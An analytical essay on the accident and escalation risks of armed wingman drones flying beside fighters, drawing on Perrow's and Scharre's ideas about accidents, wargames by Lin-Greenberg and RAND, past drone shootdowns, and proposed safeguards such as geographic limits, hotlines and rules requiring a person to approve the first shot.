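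A lost link makes a collision more likely, because the drone may turn for home while the pilot expects it to hold its position. Planners could give each drone its own height band to use when the link is lost, so that it can cross the fighter's path without a collision. Search applied the same principle by ordering a drone that was turning unexpectedly onto a heading planned in advance.

Crewed aircraft also hit each other. In July 2025 an American tanker's refuelling boom was damaged while working with an F-22, and investigators mainly blamed the boom operator's control inputs, along with errors by the fighter pilot (Stassis, 2026, *KC-46A boom mishap caused by operator and F-22 pilot errors, investigation finds*).

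There is no confirmed case of an enemy taking over a wingman drone. In 2026 the group InformNapalm claimed that Ukrainian intelligence had tricked a Russian air-defence unit into shooting down an Su-57, while Russia blamed a technical failure, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian hackers claim to have shot down a $50m SU-57 fighter*. If the claim is true, it shows that an enemy may be able to misdirect a drone by feeding false information to the people who give its orders, without breaking the encryption on those orders.

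### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose idea of tight coupling Galey borrowed, argued that some systems will have serious accidents no matter how carefully people run them. Scharre (2016) applied this argument to weapons that select their own targets in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. The first four steps below are Perrow's, and the rest are Scharre's.

1. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody foresaw.
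2. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads before people can understand and stop it.
3. Safety measures reduce these risks but cannot remove them, because nobody can test every combination of events.
4. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will therefore have a serious accident eventually, even if accidents are rare.
5. Autonomous weapons are complex and tightly coupled, and they operate among enemies who try to make them fail.
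6. Some will therefore attack targets that their operators did not intend.
7. Without a person approving each attack, a faulty weapon can keep attacking until someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition.
8. Other weapons with the same software may fail in the same way at the same time.
9. An autonomous weapon can therefore do more damage when it fails than a similar semi-autonomous one, even if it fails less often.

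Perrow's best-known example is the Three Mile Island accident, which Elish also used. Within 13 seconds, a leaking seal had indirectly shut down two cooling pumps, a closed valve had blocked the emergency supply, and a relief valve had stuck open. A repair tag hid the light that would have shown the operators that the first valve was closed. They took eight minutes to find it and more than two hours to find the stuck relief valve.

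According to a U.S. Air Force accident report, an MQ-9 had just landed at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, and its pilot had pulled the throttle back to idle, when the link failed. The drone went to full power and took off again, as programmed. Six seconds after it left the ground, the link returned and control passed back to the pilot, whose throttle was still at idle. Going around after a lost link and returning control to the pilot when the link recovers are each sensible, but together they could cut an aircraft's power just after takeoff.

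The fourth premise is the weakest. "Eventually" could mean next year or in 500 years, and an air force will retire a drone long before then. Without an accident rate, the argument cannot show that a particular drone is too dangerous to use. It works better as a reason to limit the damage from failures that nobody has predicted.

Scharre's seventh premise does not apply to a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) whose pilot approves each target, unless the pilot approves everything the software proposes. His comparison of radar-hunting weapons shows why the pilot's review matters. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. A Harpy loitering munition can search for more than two and a half hours, but it destroys itself in its first attack. A fully autonomous drone could search for as long as a Harpy and attack several wrong targets before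 landing.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" answer Perrow by citing examples such as American nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, which operate dangerous and complex machinery with very good safety records. These organisations listen to experienced operators, study their failures and let decision-making shift between headquarters and the people on the spot.

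Aircraft carrier crews show that skilled organisations can keep accidents rare, but their record may not carry over to wingman drones. Carrier crews practise the same landings every day, whereas a fighter pilot may take over a drone with new software in mid-air and then meet an enemy who has prepared a way to trick it. The Patriot units of 2003 were also experienced in their drills, but Hawley thinks those drills left them badly prepared for surprises.

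*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that both schools start too late, because engineers make most decisions about safety before a weapon enters service. It cites a study of military aviation accidents, according to which 70 to 90% of safety decisions are made at the concept stage. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The battery's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Engineers knew of the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

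This is good evidence that not every software accident is "normal" in Perrow's sense, since somebody understood the fault and could have fixed it. The paper recommends testing early versions with the people who will use them. The CCA programme does this better than Patriot's did, because pilots and maintainers are already flying prototypes. But frequent updates can also introduce new faults, so the programme needs repeated testing as well as feedback from pilots.

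Better testing also has limits. To show with 95% confidence that a drone attacks the wrong target in fewer than one engagement in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 realistic engagements without an error. They could run that many in a simulator, but not with real missiles, and the simulator may be built on the same wrong assumptions as the software. Scharre also cites estimates that even rigorous testing leaves at least 0.1 errors per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the F-35's 20 million lines would contain 2,000 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but it is difficult to know which ones are not.

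The best objection is that people make terrible mistakes too. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near Iran, and another American fighter is believed to have hit it (Gordon, 2026, *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*). Two years earlier, a US cruiser shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in an apparent friendly-fire accident (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). Pilots also lose aircraft through simple slips, as when a student in a Skyraider II attack plane reached for the wrong fuel control and had to crash-land (Scanlon, 2026, *Pilot shut off fuel supply, leading to October 2025 Skyraider II crash*).

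Critics should therefore compare drones with crewed aircraft on similar missions, not with perfection. CCAs have not yet flown enough for that comparison. If drones attacked the wrong target half as often as pilots do, that would be a strong reason to use them. It would not fully answer Scharre, who accepts that autonomous weapons may fail less often but worries about how many fail together.

### Why shared software changes the risk

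Suppose 20 drones carry two missiles each, and the software picks the wrong target in 2% of engagements. If nobody notices a problem until the drones have fired all 40 missiles,

expected wrong attacks = error rate × engagements before anyone notices = 0.02 × 40 = 0.8

Forty pilots who each made one attack with the same 2% error rate as the drones would also average 0.8 wrong attacks, but their errors would cluster differently. If the pilots' mistakes are independent, the chance of five or more wrong attacks is about one in 850. In an extreme case, the drones' software could be perfect on 98% of days, while on the other 2% a new jamming signal makes every drone choose the wrong target. The average would still be 0.8, but most days would have no wrong attacks and a few would have 40.

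Real faults will usually fall between these extremes. A new jammer might raise the whole fleet's error rate from 2% to 30%, which would lead to an expected 12 wrong attacks in 40 engagements. If someone noticed the problem after five engagements and stopped the rest, the expected number of wrong attacks would be 1.5. Stopping quickly is especially valuable when drones share software, because a wrong attack by one suggests that the others may make the same error.

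A shared software fault can affect several crewed aircraft at once. Scharre describes eight F-22s whose onboard computers all shut down when the jets crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, because of a fault that testing had missed. The pilots could still fly their aircraft without those computers, but a drone would have had to rely on whatever backup its designers had given it.

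Scharre argues that people protect against mass failure because they differ, so thousands are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. This is true when people judge independently, but it was less true of the Patriot operators, who saw similar wrong information and had learned to trust it. Human approval reduces the risk from shared software only if pilots have some evidence from another source.

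Air forces could also use different software in different drones. When the YFQ-42A crashed, the Air Force could keep flying the YFQ-44A because it had a different autopilot. Mission software from several vendors could give similar protection in a war. But a Headquarters U.S. Air Force briefing promotes reusing software on other aircraft to avoid paying twice, and reuse could spread one fault across several types. Pilots would also have to learn how each program behaves, so two well-tested programs may be safer than six.

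### Safeguards

Geographic limits stop a drone from flying or firing outside a set area. They work without a radio link, which makes them one of the best protections against a runaway drone. Planners have to leave a margin, because a drone flying at 900 kilometres an hour has a turning radius of about 2.3 kilometres at three times the force of gravity, and a missile fired inside the area can fly far beyond it. The limits also fail if the drone miscalculates its position. They should run on separate code with their own navigation check, so that a fault that sends the drone off course does not also disable them.

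An abort command lets a pilot stop an attack that the software has misjudged. It needs a working link and enough time, and it is usually too late once the drone has launched its missile. The S-70's operators apparently had no working command left. A permission to attack that expires after a minute or two unless the pilot renews it gives some of the same protection even if the link fails. The drone also needs a safe default action after the permission expires, since the MQ-9's automatic response to a lost link helped cause its accident.

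Identification systems protect friendly aircraft only while the systems are working. After the Tornado's loss, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its transponder with controllers after takeoff, and that cockpits warn of every kind of transponder failure. A drone could apply both ideas by testing its own transponder throughout the flight and reporting any fault to its pilot. This would protect the drone, but its pilot would still need to ask for other evidence before firing on an aircraft that sends no reply, because it could be a friendly fighter with a failed transponder.

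Staged testing adds one danger at a time. According to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026), the YFQ-42 fired at a digital target in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert. A mistake was therefore unlikely to hurt anyone. Later stages should include jamming, failed transponders and friendly aircraft mixed with simulated enemies, since those conditions caused trouble in 2003. However, the Headquarters U.S. Air Force briefing lists "Schedule is sacred – Concurrency is expected" among the programme's lessons. Concurrency, which means producing aircraft before testing is complete, saves time, and a software fault is fairly cheap to correct across a fleet. But officials under pressure to keep the schedule may put off the tests most likely to cause delay.

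The Senate's proposed repository of failures and near misses would help only if reports reached the people who need them. Patriot's testers, for example, had recorded its classification errors years before aircrews died from them. A useful record would give the software version and the conditions at the time, and name someone responsible for warning every unit that flies the same software. The repository should also count uneventful flights, because ten false "hostile" labels would be alarming in 50 flights but might not be in 50,000.

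According to Liang, the Senate committee's bill would also have the Pentagon's operational test office check that these systems work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". That office faces the proposed two-thirds budget cut. Three vendors' mission programs on two aircraft make six combinations to test, and if each vendor updated its program every three months, the office would have 24 new combinations to test a year. Even with full funding, it would have to concentrate on updates that affect how drones identify and attack targets. With a third of its budget, it would probably have to leave more of that work to testers inside the service that is trying to keep the programme on schedule.

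## Whether wingman drones make escalation more likely

A mistake by one drone could start a fight between two countries if either government responds with force. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side considers important. A single shot fired across a border would probably count as escalation, even if repeated patrols along it did not.

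Escalation thresholds exist only in people's minds, so the two sides can disagree about where they are. In 1995 NATO planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence site in Bosnia because the missiles suited the target, but Serb leaders saw the first use of that weapon as a major escalation. An air force that sends armed drones on a tense patrol simply because they are available could surprise an opponent in the same way.

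| Form of escalation | What happens | Past example | Example with a wingman drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate | One side knowingly crosses a line | Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War | A government orders drones to destroy a radar across the border |
| Inadvertent | One side acts on purpose but does not know the opponent has drawn a line there | UN forces advanced into North Korea in 1950, and China entered the war | A drone jams a radar to protect a patrol, and the opponent thinks an attack has begun |
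| Accidental | Something happens that no commander intended | German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940 | A drone attacks an aircraft that its software has misidentified |

Each form of escalation needs a different remedy. Threats may deter a deliberate attack, but they cannot prevent an accident or stop someone from crossing a line unknowingly. One form can also lead to another, as when Britain answered the accidental bombing of London with a deliberate raid on Berlin the next night.

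*Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, from the research organisation CNA, looked at uncrewed systems at sea and concluded that they could increase all three forms of escalation. In 2016, for example, China seized an American underwater drone and called it a hazard to navigation, while the United States said it was a vessel with sovereign immunity. But CNA also found that uncrewed systems could reduce escalation, because commanders can be patient when no lives are at stake.

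### The argument that drones raise the risk

1. Leaders are reluctant to risk the death or capture of their own pilots.
2. Drones remove most of that risk, so leaders will send aircraft more often and closer to an opponent.
3. The opponent also knows that nobody is aboard and is therefore readier to shoot.
4. More flights and readier shooters mean more clashes, any of which could grow.
5. Software acts faster than governments can consult each other, so leaders have less time to stop a clash.
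6. Each side fears losing its forces in a sudden attack and so has a reason to strike first.
7. If one side pulls back to offer a pause, the other side's software may treat the move as an opening to attack.
8. Crises will therefore start more often and be harder to end.

Reasonable evidence supports the first half of this argument. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, cites research showing that American presidents, officials and the public are more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. In a wargame he ran, players were also more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it was a drone. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force.

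The steps about speed come largely from *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, a 2020 RAND commentary by the defence researcher Burgess Laird. Laird wrote about large swarms of weapons that select their own targets, so these steps apply less to a drone that waits for a pilot's approval.

Another of Laird's warnings does apply to wingman drones, because attacking air defences is one of the main jobs planned for them. He imagines NATO using autonomous weapons against Russian air defences in Kaliningrad to help drive an invasion force out of the Baltic states. Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same radars and command posts, so Moscow might think NATO was preparing to disarm it, and might use its nuclear weapons while it still could. But crewed bombers that hit the same radars would cause much the same fear, so the drones add to the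 danger mainly by making such attacks easier to order.

### The argument that drones calm a crisis

Lin-Greenberg calls the opposing argument "remote-controlled restraint".

1. Whether a shootdown escalates depends largely on how the country that lost the aircraft responds.
2. Leaders retaliate partly to prevent further attacks and protect their country's reputation, and partly out of anger.
3. Losing a drone gives them weaker reasons of both kinds, because nobody has died.
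4. Without a prisoner or a funeral, a government can also play down the loss or even hide it.
5. Leaders will therefore respond more mildly than they would to the loss of a crewed aircraft.
6. The crisis is then less likely to grow.

Lin-Greenberg accepts that restraint may wear out if an opponent keeps shooting drones down, especially for a country with a small fleet.

Both arguments could be right, since one is mostly about how many clashes there are and the other is about how dangerous each one is:

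expected escalations = number of shootdowns × chance that each one escalates

Suppose an air force would lose two crewed aircraft to an opponent in ten years of tense patrols, and each loss had a 30% chance of leading to escalation. That gives 0.6 expected escalations. If each drone loss had a 5% chance, losing 12 drones would give the same expected number, and losing 20 would raise it to 1.0. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why evidence about retaliation cannot settle the question without evidence about how many drones would be lost.

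Lin-Greenberg has since combined the two arguments in a book. In a talk reported in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he described drones as a moral hazard, meaning that people are more willing to take a risk when they are protected from its consequences. He expects conflicts to become more frequent but generally less intense.

### What the wargames found

Lin-Greenberg's main experiment in 2022 involved 28 people with military experience, in seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as an American planning staff with 30 minutes to recommend a response to a shootdown. An invented country, Katunia, had used a surface-to-air missile to destroy an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was an MC-12 whose crew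 of four had died.

| | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery operation | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |

Three of the seven teams recommended strikes, and all three were in the crewed group. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, this would have happened by chance only once in 35 times, which is fairly strong evidence for such a small experiment. The conversations also fit the explanation. One officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator", and others joked about the loss.

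The teams that lost drones still worried about looking weak. Their plans included diplomatic protests, a show of force and threats to respond to further attacks. One team wanted fighters to escort the next drones, which would put pilots back within range of the missile that had destroyed the first one.

Lin-Greenberg tested the same idea on more people by surveying 158 American officers. He varied whether the lost aircraft had a pilot and whether the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. Officers chose among five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived, so deaths do not explain the whole difference.

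Both tests used American participants, mostly military, whereas elected leaders usually make such decisions and face more public pressure. The wargame's crewed and uncrewed aircraft also differed in value. The uncrewed Predator cost about $4 million and the crewed MC-12 about $17 million, and players regarded the Predator as old and nearly disposable. A CCA should cost about $20 million and will carry missiles and secret software. One officer in the game said the United States could send special forces or launch a strike if it lost an extremely sensitive aircraft.

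In 2020 the American research institute RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory report based partly on a wargame with autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, which an opponent could easily miss because a drone looks the same from outside whatever its setting. RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, so replacing fighters with drones could invite a challenge. One game can show that escalation through speed is possible, but not how likely it is. Laird contributed to the report, so it is not fully independent support for his warnings.

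*Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that CSIS ran in 2023, in which players with at least ten years of national security experience faced a rival great power. The researchers randomly varied what players knew about the rival's use of AI, and this had no observable effect on the players' strategy. The result is some evidence against the idea that leaders will strike first merely because the other side has advanced software, but the games didn't test what happens when that software starts to act.

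The way researchers set up a game can also determine its outcome. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes crisis games in which language models often avoided nuclear war until the organisers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Human players may behave differently, but they also respond to instructions. Lin-Greenberg asked his teams how to respond to a single loss. Teams ordered to win control of the border might have been less patient.

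### Drones that governments have lost

In October 2015 Türkiye shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Türkiye shot down a crewed Russian jet. Lin-Greenberg notes that Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two incidents are unusually comparable because they involved the same countries and happened only weeks apart. But Russia was already bombing rebels in Syria, so it is hard to say how many of the later strikes were retaliation.

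On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. President Trump approved airstrikes but called them off shortly beforehand, saying that the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of a drone. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead. Trump said that having nobody aboard made "a big, big difference", and The World (2022) likewise credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war. But a different president, or Trump on another day, might have let the airstrikes go ahead.

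In March 2023 two Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 over the Black Sea, and one of them collided with the drone, which then crashed into the sea. The United States protested and kept flying drones in the region. The incident supports the argument that drones invite riskier behavior, since the Russian pilots would probably have been more careful around a crewed plane. It also supports the argument that losing a drone is less likely to cause escalation, since the American response was mild.

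A larger incident in September 2025 also ended without a military exchange between the countries involved. About 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot some of them down. NATO held consultations and strengthened its air patrols, and Russia denied targeting Poland. The incident could have been far more dangerous if the aircraft had been crewed bombers instead of cheap drones.

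Several American drones were reportedly shot down over the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. At the end of August, Press TV's *IRGC shoots down another US MQ-9 drone over Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed an MQ-9 there. DeCamp (2026), in *Iran Says It Shot Down Another US MQ-1 Drone*, reported another claim two weeks later, during an American blockade of Iranian ports. The Pentagon had acknowledged losing an MQ-1 some months earlier. More claims followed in November, including one in Sputnik's *Iran Shoots Down US MQ‑9 Drone Over Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Most of these claims come from Iranian forces through Iranian or Russian state media. If even half are true, they fit the prediction that opponents shoot readily at drones. They are a poor test of whether losing a drone can start a war, because Iran and the United States had already gone to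 war in February.

The loss of a crewed aircraft does not always bring retaliation either. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States assembled a large naval force but did not attack. Together, these events make restraint after losing a drone look common. They do not establish how much of that restraint was due to the absence of a crew, because the stakes and the leaders also differed.

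### When a drone flies beside a fighter

Nearly all this evidence concerns drones that flew without crewed aircraft beside them. Lin-Greenberg's argument is explicitly about drones that replace crewed aircraft. A wingman drone usually flies with a crewed aircraft, so an opponent trying to shoot down the drone may kill a pilot by mistake.

In the Global Hawk case, an Iranian commander said that an American patrol plane with about 35 people aboard had been flying near the drone and that Iran had chosen not to fire at the plane. Iran could make that choice partly because the two aircraft were easy to tell apart. A fighter and a jet drone may look much more alike on radar, particularly if the drone carries equipment to imitate a larger aircraft. Confusing an opponent this way would be useful in a war, but in a crisis everyone is safer if the opponent knows which aircraft has a pilot.

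Suppose the chance of a military strike is 60% after the loss of a pilot and 5% after the loss of a drone. An opponent fires at one aircraft in a group of one fighter and two drones.

| How well the opponent can tell them apart | Chance of hitting the fighter | Chance of a strike in return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfectly | 0% | 5% |
| Wrong one time in ten | 10% | 10.5% |
| Not at all | 33% | About 23% |

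An error rate of only one in ten doubles the risk. These figures are also invented, but the pattern holds whenever leaders care much more about pilots than about drones.

Arming the drones makes escalation more likely. An opponent has time to decide how to respond to an unarmed surveillance drone, but an armed drone flying towards a radar site may be minutes from firing. This gives the site's commander a reason to shoot early, apart from the lower stakes of shooting at a machine. The fighter pilot, seeing a missile rise towards the formation, may not know which aircraft it is chasing, and could reasonably attack the launcher in self-defence before anyone learns that the missile was meant for a drone.

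### A shootdown near a disputed strait

In a hypothetical case, a coastal state claims a strait as its own, while another country regards it as international and sends regular air patrols through it. One morning the patrol is a fighter with two armed drones, one of them 40 kilometres ahead. A missile battery on the coast shoots down the leading drone.

| Move | What the side making it intends | How the other side may see it |
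| --- | --- | --- |
| The battery destroys the drone | A warning that kills nobody | A test of whether the patrols will stop |
| The patrolling country protests and sends a ship for the wreckage | To protect a missile and secret software | An excuse to enter claimed waters |
| The coastal state sends its own ship | To defend its waters and examine the drone | An attempt to steal the technology |
| Four fighters escort the next patrol | To deter another shot | Preparation for a strike on the battery |

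No government in this sequence wants a war, and each move is fairly mild. But only one pilot was at risk on the first morning, and a few days later the loss of a machine has drawn four pilots and two ships' crews within range of each other's weapons. If the battery fires again, it could kill someone, which would remove the reason for restraint.

The patrolling country could break this sequence by leaving the wreckage where it is, which is much easier if the drone erases its software when it crashes. It could also publish the drone's track and continue the patrols with unarmed drones and no fighters nearby. But this might look weak, which worried the teams in Lin-Greenberg's wargame, so leaders may prefer an escort even if it is riskier.

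Suppose the drone fires first. A coastal state fighter comes up to inspect the patrol, the drone's software wrongly classifies the fighter as about to attack, and the drone fires a missile that kills the pilot. The patrolling country has lost no aircraft. Remote-controlled restraint no longer helps, because it depends on the aircraft that was shot down having no crew. In the wargame, every team that lost a crew recommended strikes.

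The patrolling country will say it was an accident. The coastal state has little reason to believe this, since a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same. Releasing the drone's records might help, but doing so would reveal how its sensors and software work, and the coastal state could suspect that somebody had altered the records. The coastal state must also worry about the other drone, which runs the same software and may make the same mistake.

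The patrolling country would be more convincing if it gave something up than if it only explained what happened. It could order the remaining drone out at once, ground every aircraft with that software and invite outside investigators. At 900 kilometres an hour, the drone needs almost seven minutes to withdraw 100 kilometres, so the order has to come before the two countries argue about blame. The coastal state could also limit its response by shooting down the remaining drone, which would let it retaliate without killing anyone. That might not satisfy an angry public, but this option would not exist if both wingmen had pilots.

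If the fighter pilot had approved the shot, the government could not blame the software alone and would have to admit in its apology that an officer made a mistake. But the pilot might have seen that the approaching aircraft was only inspecting the patrol and refused approval.

### Flash crashes and flash wars

Some researchers fear a "flash war", in which two sides' software reacts to each other and turns a small incident into a large battle before people can intervene. The term comes from stock-market flash crashes. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered much of the loss within half an hour. Trading programs had reacted to a large automated sale and then to each other. The futures exchange stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, after which its price began to recover.

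The comparison with stock trading is useful because rival programs can behave together in ways that nobody predicted from testing either one alone. Armed forces have a harder problem than stock exchanges because enemies will not test their drones together, and no authority can stop both sides at once the way an exchange can halt trading. Exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades after the 2010 crash, whereas the damage from a missile strike cannot be undone.

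The analogy fails for wingman drones in other respects. Trading programs can place thousands of orders a second without human approval. A drone has to fly into range, it carries only a few missiles, and the US Air Force has promised that only a human operator will decide to release them. Twenty drones with two missiles each could fire 40 shots, enough for a serious skirmish but not a war. For the fighting to continue, people would have to load more missiles and order more flights.

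An analysis from the MIT Center for International Studies argues that inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. That record comes from a time when people controlled nearly all weapons, so it is only moderately reassuring about weapons controlled by software. But it suggests that a war between machines is less likely than a deliberate decision by leaders acting on false information. In August 1964 American warships in the Gulf of Tonkin misread radar and sonar and reported an attack that had not happened. The United States bombed North Vietnam the next day. A drone's mistaken report that it was under attack could have the same effect, even if everyone had hours to think.

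Leaders in the United States and China may not have hours to decide how to respond to a clash between drones. Both countries' forces would gain a great deal from striking first, according to *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Missiles can destroy aircraft on the ground and ships in port much more easily before they disperse. A drone clash could therefore frighten leaders into a decision they would not have made with more time.

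### Markings, rules and hotlines

Confidence-building measures are agreed steps that make military behaviour more predictable, such as sharing information or following rules when aircraft meet. The CNAS report recommends several for uncrewed aircraft and ships, and argues that rivals who distrust each other should start with measures they can check. Rivals can observe an aircraft's markings, position and radio broadcasts, but they cannot readily tell whether a person or software is controlling it, or under what conditions it will fire.

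Marking drones would help most to reduce the risk of killing a pilot by mistake. On peacetime patrols, a drone could broadcast that it has no crew. However, this might encourage an opponent to shoot, because it confirms that shooting the drone down would not kill anyone. The broadcast would also reveal the drone's position, so air forces would switch it off in a war. Markings are less useful for showing whether a drone is armed. The YFQ-42 can carry its missile in an internal bay, where another pilot can't see it.

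Dangerous encounters between the American and Soviet navies became fewer and less severe after the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in 1972, although Soviet warships still bumped American ones in the 1980s. According to CNAS's *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), the Russian fighter's actions against an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea would have broken this agreement if the aircraft had carried a crew. Extending the agreement to uncrewed aircraft seems worthwhile and inexpensive, but it probably would not have saved the MQ-9, because the Russian pilots were harassing it on purpose. CNAS also warns that a country could use the other side's violations as a reason to escalate.

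CNAS tested its proposed rules with Stanford's Hoover Institution in a tabletop exercise about a South China Sea crisis six years in the future. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that in the scenario an American carrier group was supporting the Philippines, and both the United States and China had large uncrewed forces. The experts who took part thought the United States should adopt the rules even if China refused. But the exercise suggested that governments might set the rules aside in a full crisis, when they want to use drones as a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a step stronger than a protest but weaker than putting people at risk. Either side could also suspend most of the proposed rules at any time.

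A hotline would be most valuable just after a drone has fired by mistake, when one government needs to explain within minutes why its other drones are turning away. It works only if the other side answers, and China has often treated military contacts as a reward for better American behaviour. Senior officers of the two countries did not speak for more than a year before December 2023. A prepared message such as "our aircraft has malfunctioned and we are withdrawing", sent by a local commander on an ordinary emergency frequency, might be more dependable than a call between capitals.

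A state can require a person to approve the first shot without an agreement with any other state. An opponent cannot verify the rule, so it will not do much to reassure a nervous battery commander, but it would prevent some of the mistakes that start a crisis. The rule should cover shots fired to defend a drone, because in a disputed strait it would be better to lose the drone than to let software shoot at a crewed fighter to save it. US policy could allow such a shot, since it exempts from senior review some supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles.
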